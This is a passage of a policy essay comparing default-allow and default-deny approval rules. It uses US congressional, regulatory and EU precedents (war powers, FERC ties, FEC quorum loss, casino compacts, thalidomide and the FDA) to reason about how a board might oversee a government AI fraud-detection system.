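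The REINS Act would weaken a president far more than the Congressional Review Act does. Whenever the other party controlled either house, that house could block every major rule by doing nothing, and no member would have to vote against a popular safety standard. Congress would also have a heavier workload than it did with reorganisation plans, because agencies often issue dozens of major rules in one year, whereas presidents submitted 126 plans in half a century.

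Supporters reply that Congress should take responsibility for rules with such large effects. Congress might also write clearer laws if it knew it would have to vote on the resulting rules. But under the bill, an administration that wanted to remove a costly regulation would also need approval from both houses, because repealing a major rule normally takes another rule.

The number of requests matters a great deal for AI too. Congress could probably vote each year on a few systems for surveillance or domestic policing, but not on every important software update in every agency.

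### Arms sales

The president must also notify Congress of large weapons sales to foreign governments. Under the Arms Export Control Act, most of these sales can go ahead 30 days after formal notice, or 15 days for NATO members and some other close allies, unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency.

Congress appears never to have stopped a sale with such a resolution. It came closest in 1986, when large majorities of both houses disapproved a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the portable Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short. In 2019, both houses passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for which the Trump administration had declared an emergency. Trump vetoed all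 three, and the attempts to override him failed.

A count of blocked sales understates Congress's influence. Reagan gave up the Stingers because he needed votes, so the objectors changed the deal even though they lost. Presidents may also avoid proposing sales that would cause a fight. The State Department has long shown sales informally to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, and has usually waited while one of them had concerns. This custom works like default-deny only as long as the administration respects it, and administrations have sometimes gone ahead despite an objection.

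Default-allow makes sense here because foreign buyers want some assurance that a deal will hold, and Congress doesn't want to vote on every order of spare parts. Congress can also pass a law to stop a one-off sale after the window closes, and it may have years to do so before the weapons are delivered. The fraud system, by contrast, could do its harm within days of day 15.

### Closing military bases

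For military bases, Congress chose default-allow to make it harder for its own members to block closures. Many members agreed that the Pentagon had too many bases, but each had good reason to save the one in their own district or state, where a closure would eliminate jobs. After a 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the effects before closing a large base, the Pentagon closed no major bases for about a decade.

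Congress changed the procedure in 1988 and refined it in 1990. Under the 1990 law, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures and an independent commission reviewed and revised it. The president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. Congress then had 45 days to pass a joint resolution disapproving the entire list, and if it didn't, the Pentagon had to carry out the closures.

Congress stopped none of the five rounds of military base closures between 1988 and 2005. In 2005 the House defeated a disapproval resolution by 324 votes to 85. Members from the affected districts could vote against the closures and tell their constituents so, while the other members had no reason to join them.

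Besides the default, the design included a rule that members couldn't amend the list, which kept them from trading votes to save each other's bases. The commission also gave them some assurance that the choices weren't partisan. An all-or-nothing vote to approve the list might have worked too, though members would have had to vote for closures openly. Congress also kept control of whether a round took place, because the Pentagon needed a new law for each set of rounds. Congress refused several requests for another round after 2005.

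Base closures are the best case in Congress for default-allow, but the argument relies on three conditions: most members wanted some closures, the people who stood to lose were well organised, and an independent body had examined every base before the disapproval period began. The politics of the fraud system are almost the opposite, because taxpayers are scattered while the agency and its contractor are organised and want approval. In that system, a rule designed to overcome loud local opposition would mostly remove a check that is already weak.

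### The 60-day limit on war

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, uses default-deny with a delayed start. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress does not authorise the fighting, the president must end the use of those forces within 60 days of the date the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier. The president can extend this deadline by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops' safety during withdrawal requires it.

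The original law also let both houses of Congress order the forces home at any time by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. According to Just Security, the law was meant to let Congress restrain a president without veto-proof majorities. But such an order is a legislative veto, and since *Chadha* most lawyers have thought it unconstitutional.

The 60-day limit doesn't depend on a legislative veto, but it has hardly worked better. Bryce Poole argues that the limit has not forced a single president to withdraw in more than five decades (Legal Theory Blog, *Poole on the War Powers Resolution and the Iran War*, 2026). Presidents of both parties have called the resolution unconstitutional, but instead of testing that claim, they have mostly argued that the limit didn't apply to the operation in question.

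*Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) describes several ways an administration can avoid the 60-day limit on hostilities. The administration can file its report without citing the provision that starts the clock. It can treat a series of strikes as separate conflicts, each with its own 60 days, as the Biden administration did with strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. It can also describe a mission as defensive, so that troops who return fire haven't been "introduced" into hostilities.

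### Libya and the boat strikes

American forces began bombing Libya in March 2011 and continued to support a NATO campaign there after the 60 days ran out in May. President Obama's administration argued that the operation was too limited to count as "hostilities," since it involved no ground troops, American forces faced little danger, and the fighting was unlikely to escalate.

On 24 June, the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. Under the statute, the failed authorisation should have been enough to end American involvement. In practice, objectors had to win a vote to stop it, and the campaign continued until October. The House was unwilling either to approve the operation or to end it, and the result was the same as it would have been under default-allow.

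The Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs, which began in the Caribbean in September 2025. As the 60-day limit approached, a Justice Department official told members of Congress that the strikes weren't hostilities, in part because drones carried out most of them and the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. The strikes continued after the 60 days passed. The Senate had rejected a resolution to stop them in October, by 51 votes to 48.

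On both occasions, the government measured hostilities by the danger to its own forces, not to the people under attack. That reading exempts more operations as machines replace soldiers. A campaign by autonomous drones might put no American at risk, so the time limit might never start to run, however many people the drones killed. A time limit on military AI would need a different trigger, such as the number of strikes.

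### The war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran was much harder to describe as something short of hostilities. It began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May.

Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock. The next day, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated", according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

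The United States had been blockading Iranian oil exports since 13 April, and on 19 April its forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine before marines boarded it. Anderson points out that the statute doesn't require an exchange of fire, which this may not have been, since only one side was shooting. The reporting duty also applies when circumstances clearly indicate that fighting is imminent, and Trump was threatening to resume the war at any moment. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities.

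More fighting followed within days. On 4 May the American military began escorting commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked American forces more than ten times in two days. On 7 May the American military bombed an Iranian port and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios this didn't restart the war, according to *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

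The Senate has a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto, but the House has one only for concurrent resolutions, which probably don't bind the president. House members who wanted to force a vote against their leaders' wishes therefore had to choose the weaker measure. On 3 June, after nine earlier resolutions had failed in one house or the other, the House voted 215 to 208 to pass a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove American forces from hostilities.

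The Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this was the first time since 1973 that both houses had passed such a direction to a president. According to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), a White House official replied that the vote had "no significance", that the measure passed only because two Republicans were absent, and that the hostilities had already ended in April.

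A joint resolution with the same support would not have ended the war either. Trump needed only a third of either house to sustain a veto, and 48 senators and 208 representatives had voted no.

In July, Trump notified Congress that military action against Iran had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). His administration argued that this was a new conflict with a new 60-day clock. Poole thinks the argument is flawed because of how the statute starts the clock. If it were right, a president could fight indefinitely by declaring a ceasefire shortly before each deadline.

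Even a time limit that started in July would have expired in September if the fighting had continued. On 24 November, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) described the administration as still pursuing the war. Democrats will control the next Congress and have promised to end the war, but they will lack the votes to overcome a filibuster alone and won't come close to overriding a veto.

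### A default that nobody can enforce

The default in the War Powers Resolution is clear enough, but the president decides whether the clock is running, and nobody else has been able to overrule that decision. Objectors in Congress need two-thirds of each house to pass a binding law against the war over a veto, the same majority they would need if the statute allowed wars to continue unless Congress objected.

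Courts could enforce the limit in principle, but they have dismissed every earlier lawsuit over the 60 days without deciding whether the president had broken the law. Some judges have treated war as a matter for the elected branches, or have waited for a clear conflict between the president and Congress. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue, which requires a personal injury. Anderson thinks that soldiers ordered to take part would have a better claim. He also suggests that the June resolution could help because it shows opposition from Congress as a whole, which courts had found missing in earlier cases.

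Presidents defend their power to use force partly by citing past operations that Congress did not resist. On this view, each time Congress lets a deadline pass without complaint, the next president has a stronger argument that no deadline exists. The resolution may therefore also matter as a formal objection, which weakens that argument even if it has no legal force. An agency that ignored an AI approval rule for years could likewise claim that its overseers had accepted the practice.

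The 60-day limit seems to have some effect. Trump sent his letter on the day it expired, and Anderson argues that presidents adjust the pace and scope of their operations so that they can claim to comply. It is hard to measure how much fighting this prevents, because there is no record of the longer operations that might have happened without the limit.

Congress has more control over money, where default-deny is much easier to enforce. The executive can't lawfully spend money Congress has not provided, and it needs thousands of officials to make the payments. In June, the administration expected to ask for tens of billions of dollars for the war. During Trump's first term, members who had failed to override his veto on the war in Yemen put limits on American involvement into later defence acts. He accepted the limits because he needed the rest of the legislation. But this pressure is slow,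 and a war can continue for months on money Congress has already provided.

Suppose the law let the fraud agency run its system for 60 days, but no longer unless Congress approved. An agency with the same freedom as the president could switch the system off on day 59, declare the deployment over, and start what it called a new one the following week. It could also argue that a system that only recommends investigations isn't really in use. The law could prevent this by counting total days of operation, defining use as any search of real records, and giving taxpayers the right to sue. It could also cut off payments to the contractor on day 60, or require software that blocks the system without a valid approval, as long as someone outside the agency controls that software.

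## When overseers cannot or will not decide

Suppose the fraud board says nothing for 14 days, the agency switches its system on under default-allow, and the system wrongly accuses thousands of people. No board member approved the system, the agency obeyed the law, and the legislature that wrote the default never saw the request. If three members had voted yes, the public would know whom to blame, and a taxpayer might be able to challenge the board's reasons in court.

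Some overseers can't decide because their board is deadlocked or has too few members, while others could decide but would rather not put their names to either answer. American courts have had to work out who is responsible in both situations, and the fullest record comes from electricity regulation.

### The tie over New England's electricity costs

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews wholesale electricity rates in the United States. It has five seats, needs three members for a quorum, and decides by a majority of those present. Power companies propose their own rates, and a new rate normally takes effect 60 days after filing unless FERC intervenes. If one seat is vacant and the other four commissioners split evenly, the rate takes effect.

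This happened in 2014 with an auction for New England's electricity capacity, in which generators sell a promise to have power available three years later. *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Brown, 2016) explains that the auction attracted too little competition, so administrative pricing rules applied. The region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion for one year. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and officials from Connecticut objected that the prices resulted from market power.

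Two commissioners wanted a hearing on the prices, and the other two wanted to approve them. One of those who favored approval, who later chaired FERC, argued that the agency had no authority to examine the prices if the auction had followed rules FERC had already approved. When the 60 days ran out, FERC's secretary issued a notice that the prices were in force.

The objectors asked a federal appeals court to review the notice, but the court dismissed the case in 2016. The law allowed appeals against an "order" of FERC, and the court reasoned that a tied commission had not made one. A court can also review an agency's failure to act, but only if the law required the agency to take a specific step. The court found that FERC was not required to hold a hearing or reject an unfair rate. It called the narrow view of FERC's authority "questionable at best" but had no power to correct it.

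The objectors could still file a separate complaint against the prices now in force. But the tie had shifted the burden of proof onto these customers, who would have to show that the prices were unfair. They argued that they would also face a stricter legal test.

### What Congress repaired

In 2018, Congress changed the law so that FERC's inaction can count as an order accepting the rate. This happens when the 60 days run out because a vacancy, incapacity or recusal has left the commissioners tied two to two, or because FERC has no quorum. Opponents can ask FERC to reconsider, and if it still cannot decide after 30 days, they can go to court. Each commissioner must also put their views on the record in writing.

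FERC has had more chances to deadlock in recent years. According to the law firm Bracewell (2023), the Senate confirms nominees more readily in pairs, one from each party, so a single vacancy can last a long time and leave the commission with two Democrats and two Republicans.

In autumn 2021, the same four commissioners tied on two important filings within about two weeks. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for some 50 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed narrowing a rule that raised the bids of state-subsidised power plants in its capacity auctions. The two Democrats supported the change and the two Republicans opposed it. Then a group of southeastern utilities proposed an automated market for short-notice electricity trades, which the Republicans supported and the Democrats opposed. Both proposals took effect despite the ties, so the companies got what they wanted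 regardless of which party supported them.

The southeastern case showed that silence can be hard to appeal because nobody signs or dates it. Wilkins and Rao (2023), in *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, recount that the sixtieth day after the last filing was Sunday 10 October, while the utilities had asked for their market to start on 12 October. FERC decided that its time had run out on 11 October. It rejected the opponents' requests to reconsider, dated 12 November, as too late, though it acknowledged that it had never explained in an order how to calculate the deadline. The court granted part of the opponents' challenge in July 2023 and sent the case back to FERC.

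Anyone who wanted to challenge the fraud board's silence could also miss the deadline to appeal, particularly if the review period had paused and restarted. The law could require the board's office to publish a dated notice when a request takes effect, and could start the appeal period from that notice.

### Whose reasons a court should judge

A court reviewing an agency normally asks whether the agency gave adequate reasons, but a tied commission has two conflicting sets of reasons. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit faced this problem in December 2023, when it first used its authority under the 2018 amendment.

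In the Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), groups representing power generators argued that a tied commission has no reasons of its own, so a court must always find its inaction arbitrary. The court rejected this argument because it would let any opponent overturn a rate that took effect through inaction just by suing. It also refused a request from Pennsylvania and Ohio utility regulators to decide for itself whether PJM's new rule was fair, because judges are not supposed to substitute their judgment for an agency's.

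The court considered all four commissioners' statements but treated the tie like an ordinary approval. It asked whether the two supporters had given a reasoned explanation based on the evidence, and found that their 86-page joint statement did so. The court therefore gave the supporters the same deference it would have given a majority.

Danly (2022), one of the two opponents on the commission, had already objected to this approach in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*. FERC's chair directs its lawyers, and the chair at the time supported PJM. Danly complained that the lawyers' brief presented two commissioners' arguments as the position of all of FERC. He thought the lawyers should have explained how the law worked, attached every commissioner's statement and taken no side. He wanted to join the case himself but decided against it because his attorneys might have faced legal liability.

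Danly also pointed out that the tie undid a majority decision. In 2019, FERC had voted two to one to make PJM apply the broader rule that PJM was now replacing. The Third Circuit answered that a company may always file a new rate, even to replace one that FERC imposed. It added that two commissioners would be a majority if only three took part. That comparison isn't quite fair, because two commissioners out of three outnumber the opposition, and here they only equalled it.

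Ohio's regulators asked the Supreme Court to rule that judges should not automatically defer to a tied commission. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2024 (Farah, 2024, *Supreme Court denies case seeking to rein in FERC*).

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, offers a precedent for the Third Circuit's method. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to pursue a complaint, so it must dismiss the complaint if the vote is tied. The law lets the complainant sue, and courts then examine the reasons of the commissioners who voted to dismiss. At both agencies, courts look to the reasons of the members who wanted the default result.

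A court could use this method for the fraud board. If two members supported the system and two opposed it, the supporters would have to defend approving it under default-allow, and the opponents would have to defend refusing it under default-deny. But a court would have less reason to defer to the supporters than in the electricity case. There, the Third Circuit relied partly on a power company's right to set its own rates unless FERC finds them unlawful. The fraud agency has no comparable right to link people's records, and the legislature presumably required three votes because it didn't trust the judgment of two. A court could still consider the supporters' reasons without giving them special weight.

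### What the repair left open

The 2018 amendment made ties reviewable, but rates still take effect by default, and a lawsuit doesn't suspend them unless FERC or the court orders it. PJM's rule was in force for 26 months before the Third Circuit upheld it. If a court took that long to strike down the fraud system, the agency could investigate the wrong people in the meantime.

The amendment also covers only two causes of silence, deadlock and the lack of a quorum. As worded, it does not apply if a commission with enough members never reaches a file. If only one commissioner remains, that person's statement might be the only reasoning a court could review. The Third Circuit noted the argument that one commissioner's views could then have the force of law, and left open whether the Constitution would allow it.

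Congress fixed only the law on electricity rates. A dispute over telephone regulation shows what can happen when a deemed-approval law has no such fix.

### More than the supporters wanted

Verizon asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop applying several rules to its broadband services. By law, such a petition counts as granted if the FCC does not deny it in time. In 2006, one of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the other four members split two to two on a draft that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. The deadline passed without a denial, so the entire petition was granted by default.

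Verizon's rivals sued and lost. Randolph (2007) wrote for the court in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* that "Congress, not the Commission" had granted the petition, so there was no FCC action to review. The rivals suggested that the court examine the reasons of the two commissioners who had supported the draft, but Randolph replied that this made no sense because those two had never wanted to grant the whole petition.

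The rivals also warned that the FCC could avoid judicial review by staying silent on any petition it wanted to grant. The court accepted that this followed from the law, but saw no sign that commissioners had abused it and presumed that they would act in good faith. The same presumption would be risky for the fraud board, because a member who privately favours the system but fears a lawsuit could keep it off the agenda until day 15.

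Verizon's case also shows why overseers might vote on parts of a request separately. Suppose two of the fraud board's four members want the system without the purchase records, and the other two want no system at all. If they vote only on the narrower version, they tie, and deemed approval gives the agency the full system, including the purchase records. If they vote on the purchase records separately, all four can refuse them, and only the rest of the system takes effect by default.

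### Boards without enough members

A tied commission can at least explain itself. A board without a quorum may have nobody with the authority to do so.

Hawaii's law on business and development permits normally treats an application as approved if the agency misses its deadline. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Maximum time period for business or development-related permits, licenses, or approvals*, as amended in 2006, makes an exception when a lack of quorum at a regular meeting caused the delay. But if a lack of quorum delays the same matter again, the agency gets no further extension unless all the parties agree.

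This rule is sensible when a meeting fails because two members are sick, but it offers little protection against a long vacancy. If a similar rule covered the fraud board and only two of its seats were filled, the first failed meeting would pause the deadline, and the second would let the system go ahead.

Recent vacancies on American federal boards have lasted much longer than that. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports a Supreme Court ruling that presidents may fire members of independent agencies. A president can also leave a seat empty by not nominating anyone.

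A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the firing of two members of PCLOB, the surveillance review board, was unlawful (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The board still had only one member in April 2026.

That month, its staff published a report on a surveillance power that Congress had to renew within weeks or let expire. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which can also bring in messages from Americans. The staff largely praised the power and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the collected data for Americans too rarely. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that the report was the work of one member and that nobody should take it seriously.

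PCLOB reviews surveillance but doesn't authorise it, so its lack of a quorum neither allowed nor stopped any surveillance. But its staff could still publish under the board's name just as Congress was deciding. If the fraud board had shrunk to one member, a favourable staff paper could likewise make the system look approved. The law should say that such a paper doesn't count as an answer.

PCLOB has been stricter about its own technology. As of September 2025, it used no AI covered by the White House's rules for agencies and planned to revisit that position once it had a quorum.

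The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost its quorum on 1 May 2025 and hadn't recovered it a year later. With fewer than four members, the FEC cannot hold hearings, make rules or enforce campaign finance law, though the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes (Garrett, Congressional Research Service, 2025). President Trump named no candidates for more than nine months, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). He chose two in February 2026, but the Senate had not scheduled a confirmation vote by that spring.

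Meanwhile, the FEC's pending enforcement matters rose from 190 in December to 195, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). In an April court filing, lawyers for the FEC (2026) said that without a quorum they had no authority to argue the merits of a lawsuit against the agency.

A quorum might not have changed much. Adav Noti, a former FEC general counsel, told WBHM that the FEC often deadlocked and accomplished little even when every seat was filled (*The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*). So a full commission would not necessarily have pursued all 195 matters.

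### If the official being overseen can empty the seats

An official who wants the fraud system benefits from empty seats under default-allow but needs a working board under default-deny, as the calculation for the five-member board showed. A president who can fire members as well as appoint them can create vacancies rather than wait for them.

Under default-allow, a president can let the fraud system go ahead by firing enough overseers that the rest cannot decide. No one has to argue for the system, and no official has to sign anything a court could examine. The firings hurt the president politically once, and after that each new system goes ahead without further effort.

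Under default-deny, a board full of the president's allies is a weaker check than an independent one. But the new members still have to approve the request under their own names, and the Senate may question them first if the law requires confirmation. The president could also try to avoid the board by claiming an emergency or arguing that the approval law is unconstitutional.

This favours default-deny when the request would expand the president's power, but some requests would restrain it. Suppose an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside the government, needs the board's permission to use an AI system to search for corruption in the president's office. Under default-deny, the president can block the investigation by emptying the board. The FEC similarly needs four votes to act against a politician, so its failure to act protects whoever is under suspicion. A law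 on government AI might therefore exempt tools for overseeing the executive, or send those requests to a body whose members the president can't remove.

### If members stay away on purpose

Members can also prevent a decision by boycotting a meeting, and whether this helps them depends on the voting rule. The fraud board needs three votes for any decision, so a member who favors the default outcome gets the same result by staying away as by voting for it. Under default-deny, an opponent's absence withholds a vote to approve the system, while under default-allow, a supporter's absence withholds a vote to block it. However, the boycott makes it harder to see who was responsible for the result.

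Under a rule like FERC's, where a majority of those present decides but at least three members must attend, a boycott can reverse the result. The table shows the case where only three members remain and the one in the minority stays away.

| Members' views | If all three attend | If the minority member stays away under default-allow | If the minority member stays away under default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
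| Two for, one against | Approved | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Two against, one for | Refused | Goes ahead | Blocked |

A lone supporter can therefore defeat two opponents under default-allow, and a lone opponent can defeat two supporters under default-deny. The two defaults differ, however, in how long the boycott has to last. In August 2025, more than 50 Democrats in the Texas House left the state to deny it the two-thirds attendance it needed to pass a new map of congressional districts. They came back after about two weeks, and the House passed the map.

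A two-week absence only delayed the map, but it would be long enough for the fraud board's deadline to pass. Under default-allow, the lone supporter could return on day 15 with the system already approved. Under default-deny, the lone opponent would have to stay away for as long as the request was pending, which would be harder to pass off as illness or a busy schedule.

### Casino agreements that the Interior Secretary won't sign

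Some overseers have enough members, time and authority to decide, but still prefer not to answer. US Interior Secretaries have done this for decades with agreements about casinos on Native American land.

Under a 1988 law, a tribe that wants to run casino-style games normally needs an agreement with the state, called a compact. The secretary of the interior has 45 days to approve or disapprove it. If the secretary does neither, the compact counts as approved, but only to the extent that it complies with the law. Tribes had feared that an indifferent or hostile department could otherwise hold up their compacts indefinitely.

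Washburn, who had previously run Indian affairs at the department, found in *Agency Pragmatism in Addressing Law's Failure* (2018) that the secretary had let compacts take effect this way more than 75 times since 1996, while sending a letter objecting to parts of them on legal grounds. In 1996, the Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that let tribes sue states for refusing to negotiate in good faith. States could then demand more from the tribes, such as a larger share of casino revenue, and a tribe whose compact the secretary rejected might have had no way to get a better one.

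By staying silent, the secretary avoided endorsing terms that the department's lawyers doubted, and also avoided rejecting the compact, which would have punished the tribe for the state's demands. This silence is more informative than most because the letters show everyone that the department read the compact and what it thinks is wrong with it. But the tribe then bears the risk that a court will strike down the doubtful terms. Washburn also asks whether a court should defer to such a letter, which is a strange question because the department uses the letter to criticise the agreement that the secretary approved by staying silent.

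The practice continued in 2026. *How 'Approval by Operation of Law' Became the Default in 2026*, an article published on a trade site that August, lists compacts in Kansas, Washington and Montana that took effect after 45 days of silence. It suggests that the department wanted to save staff time, stay out of lawsuits and avoid taking a position. These motives are plausible, but the article cites no official who confirms them.

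Two Oklahoma compacts were more contentious because the governor had negotiated them but the state legislature never ratified them. The department let them take effect anyway. The secretary's silence gave them federal approval but did not settle whether the governor had the authority to make them, and *Interior Lets UKB, Kialegee Oklahoma Gaming Compacts Take Effect* (2026) notes that questions about them remain in the state courts.

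A court can review the secretary's silence, though it couldn't review FERC's in 2016, because the two laws are worded differently. In *Amador County v. Salazar* (2011), the appeals court held that since a compact is approved "only to the extent" it is lawful, the secretary must reject an unlawful one. The electricity law declared unfair rates unlawful, but Brown read that as a general goal that didn't require FERC to reject any particular rate.

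The fraud board's law could use the wording of the casino law. If silence approved the system only to the extent that it complied with privacy law, and the board had a duty to refuse unlawful requests, a taxpayer could sue without finding out why the board stayed silent, because the judge would only need to compare the system with the law. This would not help with a system that was lawful but unwise, and the legislature wanted the board to judge whether systems were wise.

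### When European governments abstain

In some cases where national governments can't or won't decide, the European Union instead lets the European Commission decide. When the Commission proposes to renew the approval of a pesticide ingredient, a committee of national governments votes on the draft. Either side needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches it, the result is "no opinion". The Commission can then take the draft to an appeal committee, and if that committee also reaches no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft.

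This happened in 2023 with glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Some studies have linked it to cancer, though the EU's agencies did not classify it as a carcinogen. Its approval was due to expire on 15 December. The first committee voted in October and the appeal committee in November, but neither reached a qualified majority. France and Germany were among the countries that abstained. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, with some conditions.

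Abstaining spared EU governments from defending a yes or no vote at home. The European Commission counted 17 decisions in 2015 and 2016, on products such as glyphosate and genetically modified crops, that it had to make because governments would not take a position. In 2017 it proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing how each country voted, but the proposal stalled.

This arrangement assigns responsibility better than deemed approval does, because the Commission adopts the decision in its own name and gives reasons, and people with standing can challenge it in the EU's courts. However, the Commission had also written the draft, so when the governments deadlocked, the final decision went to the body that wanted the approval. An equivalent rule for the fraud board would let the agency's head approve the system if the board failed to agree. Taxpayers would know whom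 to sue, but nobody outside the agency would have approved the system.

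## Automatic approval and shot clocks in regulation

Legislatures often try to speed up slow regulators by setting a deadline, and some also treat a request as approved if the regulator misses the deadline. Drug makers, chemical companies and builders have worked under such rules for decades. The US Congress reversed the default for drugs in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016, so that companies could no longer go ahead without an answer.

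### Thalidomide and the 60-day drug law

Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who joined the agency as a medical officer in August 1960, recalled in an oral history published by the FDA that reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day of every application to send a letter if they had concerns. The agency feared that somebody would be "asleep at the switch", which Kelsey understood had happened once.

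A reviewer who wasn't satisfied could tell the company that its application was incomplete. As Bren (2001) explains in the FDA's magazine, the application then counted as withdrawn, and the 60 days started again when the company resubmitted it with more data. Reviewers had to be specific about what was missing. Kelsey recalled that it wasn't "sporting" to hold back an objection until the time had nearly run out.

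In September 1960, Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. Her supervisors thought it would be an easy case for a beginner. But she found many of the clinical reports read like testimonials, and the chemist and pharmacologist on the file also found gaps. The FDA told the manufacturer, Merrell, that the application was incomplete. Several times, Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found it inadequate, and the clock restarted. Merrell wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sleeping pills, and its representative complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was unreasonable.

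The first 60 days ended in November 1960. A British doctor's letter linking thalidomide to nerve damage did not reach the FDA until early 1961. The letter led Kelsey to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell had no good evidence that it was. On 30 November 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. Bren gives an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries.

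Kelsey therefore had to object before anyone at the FDA knew of the danger. She could do so because the law let her reject an application for failing to show that the drug was safe. If the fraud board could object only after finding a specific harm, it would often have no grounds by day 14.

Thalidomide still reached American patients because the 60-day rule covered sales, not experiments. Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors on an "investigational" basis. The doctors gave it to nearly 20,000 people, including several hundred pregnant women, and 17 children were born in the United States with deformities linked to the drug. Kelsey said the FDA learned how widely Merrell had distributed the drug only after the company withdrew its application.

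### What changed in 1962

Congress reversed the default that October. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) prohibit selling a new drug without an approval in effect. The government has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it, unless both sides agree to more time. If the FDA misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The law also lists insufficient information about safety as a reason to refuse approval.

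The tests required by the new law might not have stopped thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who argue that the tests would probably have missed the birth defects, because laboratories rarely used the strain of rodent that would have revealed them. The FDA had already held the drug back for over a year without those tests, because of other gaps in the file. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of a persistent reviewer than for either default. Under default-allow, Kelsey had to object again before each deadline, and a less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

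Reviews then became much slower. *Deadly Overcaution*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group critical of the FDA, says the average review took seven months in 1962 and 30 months in 1967. *FDA Drug Approval*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that by May 1979 the FDA had approved only 52% of 132 applications submitted in 1975. According to Econlib, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the average number of new drugs fell from 43 a year in the decade before the amendments to 16 a year in the decade after.

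The new default can't be solely to blame, because the same law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, not just that they were safe. Applications also grew longer. Kelsey remembered the thalidomide file as four volumes, each the size of a city phone book, and later files as 150 to 200 volumes or more. A regulator whose rules approved applications by default after 60 days would also have struggled to read files that long, and more drugs might have reached the market with their applications unread.

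In 1992, Congress found a way to speed up reviews without restoring automatic approval. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act made companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. If it missed too many, it risked losing the fees. The median time to approve a new drug fell from 22 months in 1992 to less than 12 in 1999, according to the FDA's *About CDER*. Some of the improvement came earlier. GAO auditors found that the average approval time had already fallen from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992.

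These gains have mostly lasted. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months in 2024, and Silverman's *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (2026) reports that the 2025 medians matched the FDA's goals. But the FDA lost many staff in 2025. Becker’s Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) cites an investment bank's estimate that the agency missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). A shortage like this now makes patients wait, whereas under the 1938 rule it would have put unreviewed drugs on sale.

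### New chemicals

Congress reversed the default for industrial chemicals much later. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days or restrict the chemical, but if it did nothing, the company could begin production. By 2005, companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500. The other 90% or so passed without restrictions, and the outcome alone didn't show which ones the EPA had studied carefully.

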